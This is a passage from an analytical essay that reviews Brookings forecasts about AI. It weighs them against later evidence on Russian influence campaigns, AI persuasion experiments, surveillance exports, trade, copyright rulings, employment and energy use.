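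Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to Russian accounts. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many posts from these accounts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organizations and 35 from politicians.

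Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure to the posts and changes in opinions or votes, even when they counted abstaining or choosing a third party as a gain for Trump. Their central estimate was that the posts lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a range from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78, close to his 0.77-point winning margin in Wisconsin.

The study doesn't settle the matter, because it was observational and covered only Twitter, while some of the ads Kamarck quotes ran on Instagram. A national sample of this size also contains few Black voters from Detroit or Milwaukee. The study also leaves out the emails that Russia stole and leaked, which may have mattered more than the posts. But it does undermine Polyakova's figure of three cents a person. Facebook's total, which Eady and colleagues give as 126 million, counts everyone who could have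 seen Russian content over two years, whether or not they looked at it.

### Making the material and getting people to see it

Polyakova and Kamarck both conflate three claims: that people can make this kind of material, that it reaches voters, and that it changes votes.

Faking a politician's voice is now easy. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire Democrats received a call in a cloned version of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary, which he won by a wide margin. Steve Kramer, an American consultant who had worked for one of Biden's Democratic rivals, commissioned the call and said he wanted to warn people about AI. Federal regulators fined him $6 million, though a New Hampshire jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

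That was a recording, so it couldn't adapt to the voter as Kamarck imagined. A month earlier, Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, had used an AI caller that could. Named Ashley, it held conversations with voters, told them it was an AI and had a deliberately robotic voice. Daniels lost her primary.

Russia has also done much of what Polyakova expected. Check First and Reset Tech, two groups that investigate online manipulation, reported in *Operation Overload* (2025) that a pro-Russian campaign was generating images and cloning voices with publicly available AI tools. The campaign made 587 pieces of content between September 2024 and May 2025, up from 230 in the year to June 2024. Its operators also emailed their fakes to journalists and fact-checkers and asked them to investigate, apparently hoping that a debunking would bring attention that their posts had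 not.

Covert influence operations that use AI have struggled mainly to get attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. However, OpenAI can only report the operations it catches, and it can't see how people use open-weight models on their own computers.

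The 2026 midterms are a better test, because American campaigns have real supporters and large budgets. They spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans, who lost badly, spent about 90 percent of it. Tadepalli argues that if the ads had worked, Republicans would have done better than their polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, since Republicans might have done worse without the ads. The results for chatbots that text voters are more informative. In one campaign, only 1.7 percent of the voters contacted replied, although 10 to 20 percent of those who did kept texting for an hour or more. Most people would likewise hang up on Kamarck's phone call.

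### How much AI changes minds

AI is very persuasive when people agree to talk to it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes and then rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

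Elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, moved people 8.3 points toward their side. AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In a separate experiment, it raised more than three times as much money for charity as canvassers did.

Most of the AI's advantage came from the volume of text it produced. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. This matters for Kamarck's forecast because an AI on the phone has to talk at a speed people can follow, and 294 words take about two minutes to read aloud. An AI caller might therefore be only as persuasive as a champion debater, though a campaign could run thousands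 of AI callers at once.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. So a campaign would have to reach people shortly before they voted, or keep reaching them.

Policy opinions are also easier to move than votes. In experiments around the 2024 US election, a six-minute conversation with a chatbot moved support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. That is still more than a typical video ad achieves. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign ads in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants.

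Targeting has mattered less than Polyakova expected. Argyle (2025) tested four kinds of AI persuasion and found that all four changed attitudes. But neither tailoring the message to the person nor letting the person reply worked much better than a single generic message. If so, a Russian campaign would gain little from the detailed personal data that Polyakova thought would make its propaganda precise.

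All these experiments gave the AI a willing audience. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

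A one-point shift could decide a state as close as Wisconsin was in 2016, if it carried over to votes. But this kind of campaign requires control of a chatbot that people already use every day. Russia doesn't control one that many Americans use, but several American companies do. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that influence will pass to the companies that build these systems and can decide what their models argue for. Neither Brookings essay considered this possibility.

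People do seem bad at telling fact from fiction in conversation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could raise belief as well as lower it, and participants trusted it more when it promoted the conspiracy. But a later correction reversed the increase in belief, and instructing the AI to say only accurate things made it much worse at spreading the theory. The debunking also influenced the mock social media posts participants wrote afterward far more than the conspiracy did. Polyakova was right that AI could make falsehoods persuasive, but people can still recover from them, and her prediction that the line between fact and fiction would vanish was too strong.

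### Russia's control of its own internet

Polyakova also expected AI and personal data to help Russia control its own people, which she called "digital authoritarianism". Russian law already gave the security service access to internet traffic through a system called SORM, and Moscow had about 170,000 cameras, at least 5,000 of them with facial recognition. But she thought the state's capacity was limited. When the messaging app Telegram refused to hand over its encryption keys in 2018, the government tried to shut the app down by blocking tens of millions of internet addresses. This disrupted banking and online games, but Telegram kept working.

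Polyakova and Meserole (2019) covered much of the same ground in *Exporting digital authoritarianism*, but Brookings published that paper under a different project, Democracy & Disorder. By then at least 105,000 of Moscow's cameras had facial recognition. Russia had also passed a "sovereign internet" law requiring internet providers to install equipment that could block banned sites automatically. Polyakova and Meserole thought putting the law into effect would be "costly if not impossible".

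Blocking individual services turned out to be possible. Russia gave up its ban on Telegram in 2020, but new equipment that inspects the traffic itself lets the regulator slow or block one service without cutting off every address it might use. Russia slowed Twitter this way in 2021 and blocked Facebook and Instagram after invading Ukraine in 2022. In August 2025 it began restricting voice calls on Telegram and WhatsApp, and from September new phones had to come with Max, a state-backed messaging app. Local authorities also shut down mobile internet repeatedly that year, usually citing Ukrainian drones. In February 2026 Russia moved to block WhatsApp entirely and slowed Telegram again.

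Polyakova was therefore right about the direction but gave too much weight to the Telegram failure. She also expected Russia to use personal data to target people more precisely, but most of the new control has come from blocking, legal threats and pressure on companies. AI has mattered more in policing public places. In 2019 Nikolai Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester, and police arrested him days later. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that police had probably used facial recognition to find him, and that this violated his rights.

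### Who buys Chinese surveillance

In their Brookings essay on US–China relations, Hass and Balin feared that China would, "more by default than design", export its surveillance methods to leaders who wanted tighter control of their citizens. The exports had already begun. Polyakova and Meserole counted at least 18 countries using Chinese surveillance and monitoring systems in 2019, and at least 36 whose governments had attended Chinese-led training on subjects such as "information management". In Ecuador, 4,300 government cameras sent footage to the intelligence services.

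The main dispute is whether China pushes these systems or other governments seek them out. War on the Rocks' *Understanding and Rolling Back Digital Authoritarianism* (2020) argued that local politics mattered more than Chinese strategy in determining who bought the technology and how they used it. If so, the sanctions on Chinese suppliers that Polyakova and Meserole recommended might just send buyers to other suppliers.

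The best evidence on this comes from the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, who found in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import facial recognition from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. Imports of American AI and of other advanced Chinese technologies showed no such pattern. The timing suggests that demand drives much of the trade, as Hass and Balin suspected. The imports also coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but they may not have caused it, since a government planning a crackdown might buy cameras and weaken its courts at the same time.

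There is stronger evidence that the technology works for the government that uses it. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the same four economists compared protests across China with local governments' purchases of facial recognition and found that officials bought more after unrest. Good weather normally brings more people out to protest, but this effect was weaker in places that had bought more of the technology. The companies that won these contracts later produced more software, including for commercial customers, so repression at home helped build the industry that now exports the technology.

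Russia also exports surveillance technology, which Hass and Balin did not discuss. Kazakhstan, Belarus and Kyrgyzstan have systems modeled on Russia's SORM, and a Russian supplier, Protei, has sold to telecom companies in countries including Iraq, Qatar, Mexico and Venezuela. Polyakova and Meserole thought the Russian model might eventually spread further than China's, because a government can adopt it without much money or a national firewall.

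## Trade, jobs and energy

### Trade and the cost of distance

Facial recognition is one AI product that countries buy and sell. In his Brookings essay, Joshua Meltzer asked how AI would affect trade in everything else. He thought companies that could predict demand and track their stock would manage long supply chains more cheaply. Factories whose machines share data might also hire foreign specialists for a single task, such as design. But robots and 3D printing make cheap labor less important, so some production might return to rich countries, and poorer ones would lose factory jobs before growing rich from them. (Meltzer calls this "premature industrialization", after the economist Dani Rodrik. Rodrik's phrase was premature deindustrialization.)

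Meltzer did not estimate which effect would be larger. Early evidence suggests that production has not returned on a large scale. In *Is US Trade Policy Reshaping Global Supply Chains?* (2023), Freund, Mattoo and colleagues found that American imports shifted from China to other countries after the 2018 tariffs, with no consistent sign of production returning to the United States. In *Robots, Tasks, and Trade*, Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers found that rich-country industries that adopted robots bought more from poorer countries, apparently because they produced more and needed more parts.

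Meltzer's best evidence is about translation. In 2014 eBay replaced Bing's translations of item titles with its own machine learning system, starting with English and Spanish. Meltzer cited a working paper in which eBay exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America then rose by 17.5 percent, and their value by 13.1 percent. He compared this to moving the countries closer together, since a 10 percent cut in the distance between two countries goes with 3.51 percent more trade revenue. If every 10 percent adds the same amount, better translation was equivalent to cutting the distance by about 37 percent (Meltzer wrote "over 35 percent"). If the gains from successive 10 percent cuts compound instead, the equivalent cut is about 31 percent.

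*Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2019) gives a lower published estimate, a 10.9 percent increase in exports. Brynjolfsson told MIT News that this was like making the world 26 percent smaller (*When machine learning packs an economic punch*). By Meltzer's conversion, shrinking the world by 26 percent corresponds to only about 9 percent more revenue, so the comparison probably uses a different measure of trade from the 10.9 percent.

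Even the smaller effect is impressive given how modestly the translations improved. Expert judges accepted 90 percent of the new Spanish titles, up from 82 percent of the old ones. Trade also rose by 1.06 percent for each extra word in an item's title, as one would expect if translation was the cause. But eBay was an easy case, because neither buyers nor sellers had to change how they worked, and Brynjolfsson warned against expecting such quick results elsewhere. Meltzer also reported that 97 percent of American small businesses on eBay export, compared with 4 percent of those offline. That comparison is less informative, because a business that wants foreign customers has a good reason to join eBay.

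Meltzer discussed trade in hardware only in a short paragraph at the end, where he named ordinary processors (CPUs) as the key component, although he had earlier identified graphics chips. Hardware has since become the most visible link between AI and trade. The World Trade Organization estimated in October 2025 that chips, servers and other AI-related goods accounted for nearly half the growth in world goods trade in the first half of that year, despite export controls on the best chips.

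### Moving data across borders

Meltzer argued that AI developers need data from many countries, so laws that keep data inside a country would hinder them. He expected small countries to suffer most, since China and the United States have enough people to supply their own data. His example was speech recognition, which needs recordings of local slang and uncommon words.

OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recognition system released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. The company found that the error rate in a language roughly halved with every 16-fold increase in training data, so a language with 1/256 as much data would have about four times the error rate. Meltzer was right that speakers of smaller languages get worse products when data is scarce. But Whisper's recordings came from the open internet, so the main constraint was how much speech people had put online, and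 looser rules on moving data would not have added much.

He also worried about the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts companies' use of personal data for purposes other than the one they collected it for. The law has mostly caused delays. Meta paused its plan to train its AI on Europeans' public posts in June 2024, after the Irish regulator objected, and went ahead about a year later.

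### Copyright and training data

Training an AI system usually involves copying works that are often under copyright. American law permits some copying without permission as fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. Meltzer thought fair use might cover training but wrote that, for more complex uses of data, this "remains to be tested".

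In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on whether training AI on books is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) welcomed this distinction as nuanced. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence that their market was harmed, but he added that plaintiffs with better evidence would often win. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* emphasizes that each judge tied his ruling closely to the facts of the case.

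Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls it the largest recovery ever in a copyright suit and notes several appeals. Because the parties settled, no appeals court has reviewed Alsup's view of training.

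Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that the first American appellate ruling on AI training and fair use went against the developer, Ross Intelligence. Ross, a startup, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judges' opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each pairing a question with four to six passages graded from great to irrelevant. The contractor based many of the questions on headnotes, the short statements of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw database.

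On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit held that using 2,243 of these headnotes was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, stressed that Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used Westlaw's material for a very similar purpose. Ross lost even though its search engine showed users only the judges' own words. A company that trains a chatbot on novels can still argue that it isn't selling novels, but one that trains on news articles and answers questions about the news is closer to Ross's position.

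Part of the dispute is whether headnotes deserve copyright. Under the merger doctrine, the law does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express the idea, and a headnote has to state a point of law accurately and briefly. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges got this wrong. If so, the ruling is less relevant to novels or journalism, whose writers have far more freedom to choose their words.

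The larger test is a group of lawsuits against OpenAI in New York. In a brief opposing OpenAI's request for judgment without a trial, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argued that companies can already buy licenses for training data, so taking it for free harms that market. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, defends training as fair use and calls these cases the most important opportunity yet to settle the question. Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that American courts had not settled it as of November 5, 2026.

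Meltzer also wrote that the European Union had no exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. Within months, the EU's 2019 copyright directive allowed research institutions to mine works they can lawfully access, and anyone else to do so unless the rights holder opts out. Lawyers disagree about whether these exceptions cover generative AI, as Verfassungsblog (2025) explains. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, has taken the question to the EU's Court of Justice in a case against Google. The court held a hearing but had not ruled by April 2026, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026).

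Meltzer's main worry about foreign copyright law was that a model trained legally in the United States might be illegal elsewhere. Getty Images argued in an English court that Stability AI's image generator was itself an infringing copy that the company had brought into Britain. The judge rejected this in November 2025 because the model doesn't store the pictures, but she gave Getty permission to appeal. The EU has moved closer to what Meltzer feared. Its AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for respecting opt-outs under EU copyright law, and EU lawmakers meant this to apply wherever the models were trained.

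### Who was expected to lose work

Meltzer expected AI to speed up job losses among low-skilled factory workers. Mark Muro reached a similar conclusion about places in his Brookings essay. His group took the McKinsey Global Institute's estimates of how much of each occupation's work machines could do and applied them to the mix of jobs in each area. The group estimated that machines could do more than half of the work in Kokomo, Indiana, and Hickory, North Carolina, compared with 40 percent in San Jose and 39 percent in Washington, D.C.

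Earlier computers had mainly displaced people in the middle of the pay scale, such as clerks and production workers. Muro thought AI would affect lower-paid jobs, such as preparing food, and warned that it might eventually threaten better-paid work too. He proposed concentrating federal investment in about ten promising mid-sized cities, because small grants to many struggling places had rarely turned them around.

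In Brookings' *The role of AI in education and the changing US workforce*, Elizabeth Mann Levesque listed the abilities that seemed safest from automation: problem solving, teamwork, critical thinking, communication and creativity. She wanted schools to teach them in every subject and colleges to work with employers on retraining. She feared that schools serving richer families would adapt first, leaving poorer students further behind. She did not predict that manual workers would be replaced first, and a footnote citing McKinsey puts physical work in unpredictable surroundings among the hardest tasks to automate. That assessment has held up better than the hope that communication and creativity would be safe, now that AI can write essays and software.

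Hass and Balin's Brookings essay on China cites three job-loss forecasts, which measure different things. Researchers at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, judged 10 percent of American jobs to be at high risk of automation. Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, predicted that about a third of men aged 25 to 54 could be out of work by mid-century. The investor Kai-Fu Lee thought it would be technically possible to automate 40 to 50 percent of American jobs within ten to twenty years. Lee could be right without anyone losing a job, if employers found the machines too expensive or customers preferred people.

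By the end of 2019, Muro's own group had reached a different result. Muro, Whiton and Maxim's *What jobs are affected by AI?* (2019) used a method by the economist Michael Webb, who compared the wording of AI patents with descriptions of the tasks in 769 occupations. An occupation counts as more exposed if more of its tasks resemble what the patents describe. Workers with bachelor's degrees were more than five times as exposed as those with only a high school education. The two results differ partly because McKinsey's estimates covered every kind of automation, including robots, while Webb's method covered only AI.

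The places considered most exposed to AI also changed. A later Brookings paper, which the think tank AEI discusses, found the greatest exposure in large cities, especially on the coasts, where most office workers live. But exposure only means that AI can do, or help with, some of a person's work. A lawyer who uses AI to draft contracts might lose clients or take on more.

### What has happened to employment

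*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, has the clearest evidence of harm. It uses monthly payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for millions of Americans. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed ones since late 2022, even after accounting for changes that affected each employer as a whole. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline. Employment of software developers in the youngest group fell by nearly 20 percent from its peak. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, rather than to help them do it.

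The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic cut back. Comparing workers within the same employer rules out anything that affected all of its staff equally, but not a decision to stop hiring junior programmers for financial reasons. The pattern remained when the researchers left out technology companies and computer jobs, so a technology slump is unlikely to explain all of it.

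Studies of the whole workforce have found much less. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), by Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, found that the US mix of occupations had changed only slightly faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than when the internet was spreading, and that the shift had begun before ChatGPT appeared. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They reported in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) that AI had had almost no effect on either, and ruled out an average effect above 1 percent. The typical user saved about 3 percent of working time.

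These results are compatible because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, so employers can hire fewer of them without much change in the national figures. Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found a similar pattern in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026). Unemployment had not risen systematically among the most exposed workers, but people aged 22 to 25 were about 14 percent less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022. This drop was barely statistically significant. The studies suggest that AI has made it harder to start some office careers but has not yet caused mass unemployment. The payroll and survey data all predate the much more capable AI agents of late 2026.

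So far, AI has affected junior office workers before factory workers, the reverse of what Meltzer expected. Muro's concern for smaller places may still prove sound. In January 2026 Brookings published research by Manning, Aguirre and colleagues on how well workers exposed to AI could cope with losing a job, given their savings, age, skills and local job market. Most could cope fairly well, but about 6.1 million, 86 percent of them women, could not. These were mainly clerical workers and were concentrated in smaller cities. The public is more worried than the data alone would justify. In Brookings' average of several polls, about three-quarters of adults fear that AI will lead to job losses.

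### Victor's four effects on energy and climate

In his Brookings essay, David Victor expected AI to affect energy and climate in four ways:

- **Supply:** Better underground maps would make oil and gas cheaper to extract, while better forecasts and controls would help wind and solar farms. Victor suspected that oil and gas were gaining more.
- **Demand:** Software would automatically shift electricity use to cheaper hours and cut waste, saving more than the few percent that simple reminders achieve.
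- **Climate modeling:** AI would combine global models with local records, such as insurance claims, to show what warming would do to a particular place.
- **Adaptation:** Local officials would get better advice about rare disasters, which cause most of the damage, and poor communities might benefit most.

Victor did not think the first two would solve climate change. An efficient market gives people what they want at the lowest price, and it will also produce pollution if polluting is free, so governments would still have to tax or limit emissions. He hoped smarter markets would make a carbon tax more practical, because software could respond to prices that busy people ignore.

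Researchers have measured some of these savings, mostly in well-controlled settings. Google and DeepMind reported in 2019 that predicting wind output 36 hours ahead had raised the value of electricity from 700 megawatts of wind farms by about 20 percent. The comparison was with making no advance commitments to the grid, so an ordinary forecast would have captured part of the gain. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports that an AI system cut energy use by 9 and 13 percent at two commercial sites where it ran the cooling.

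Saving energy is harder in homes. Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (2022), followed about 1,400 Californian households for 18 months and found that smart thermostats had no significant effect on energy use, because people overrode the efficient settings. Victor had relied on automation to get around people's lack of interest in their electricity use, but people still cared enough about the temperature to change it themselves.

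AI has improved weather forecasting more than Victor anticipated, but it is still weak at predicting rare disasters. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that a conventional physics-based model still beat leading AI models at predicting record heat, cold and wind. AI models learn from past weather, which contains no examples of unprecedented extremes. For adaptation, Victor had proposed forecasts that help farmers decide when to plant. In 2025 the Indian government sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers, though that figure doesn't show how many planted differently or harvested more.

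### The electricity that AI uses

Victor's essay leaves out the electricity that AI itself uses, an understandable omission in early 2019. Masanet and colleagues later estimated in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020) that data centers used about 205 terawatt-hours in 2018, only 6 percent more than in 2010, although they were doing several times as much computing. More efficient equipment had offset nearly all the growth.

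It no longer does. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and that their use would grow roughly 15 percent a year to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. The agency's 2026 update, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, reported that it rose 17 percent in 2025. These totals include ordinary computing as well as AI, but the IEA considers AI the main reason for the increase. American data centers are on track to double their electricity use by 2030, and fossil fuels supply much of the electricity that AI runs on, according to CFR's *The Dirty Energy Powering AI*.

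AI could still prevent more emissions than its data centers cause. The IEA put emissions from data centers' electricity at about 180 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, rising to about 300 million by 2035. It calculated that wide adoption of existing AI applications in industry, transport and buildings could avoid about 1.4 billion tons in 2035, roughly 5 percent of energy-related emissions. But that reduction is only a scenario, while the data centers are already being built, and the IEA saw no momentum that would ensure such wide adoption. Even the full 5 percent would be far short of the 60 to 100 percent cut that Victor thought necessary to stop warming, so his case for a carbon price or other limits on emissions still holds.
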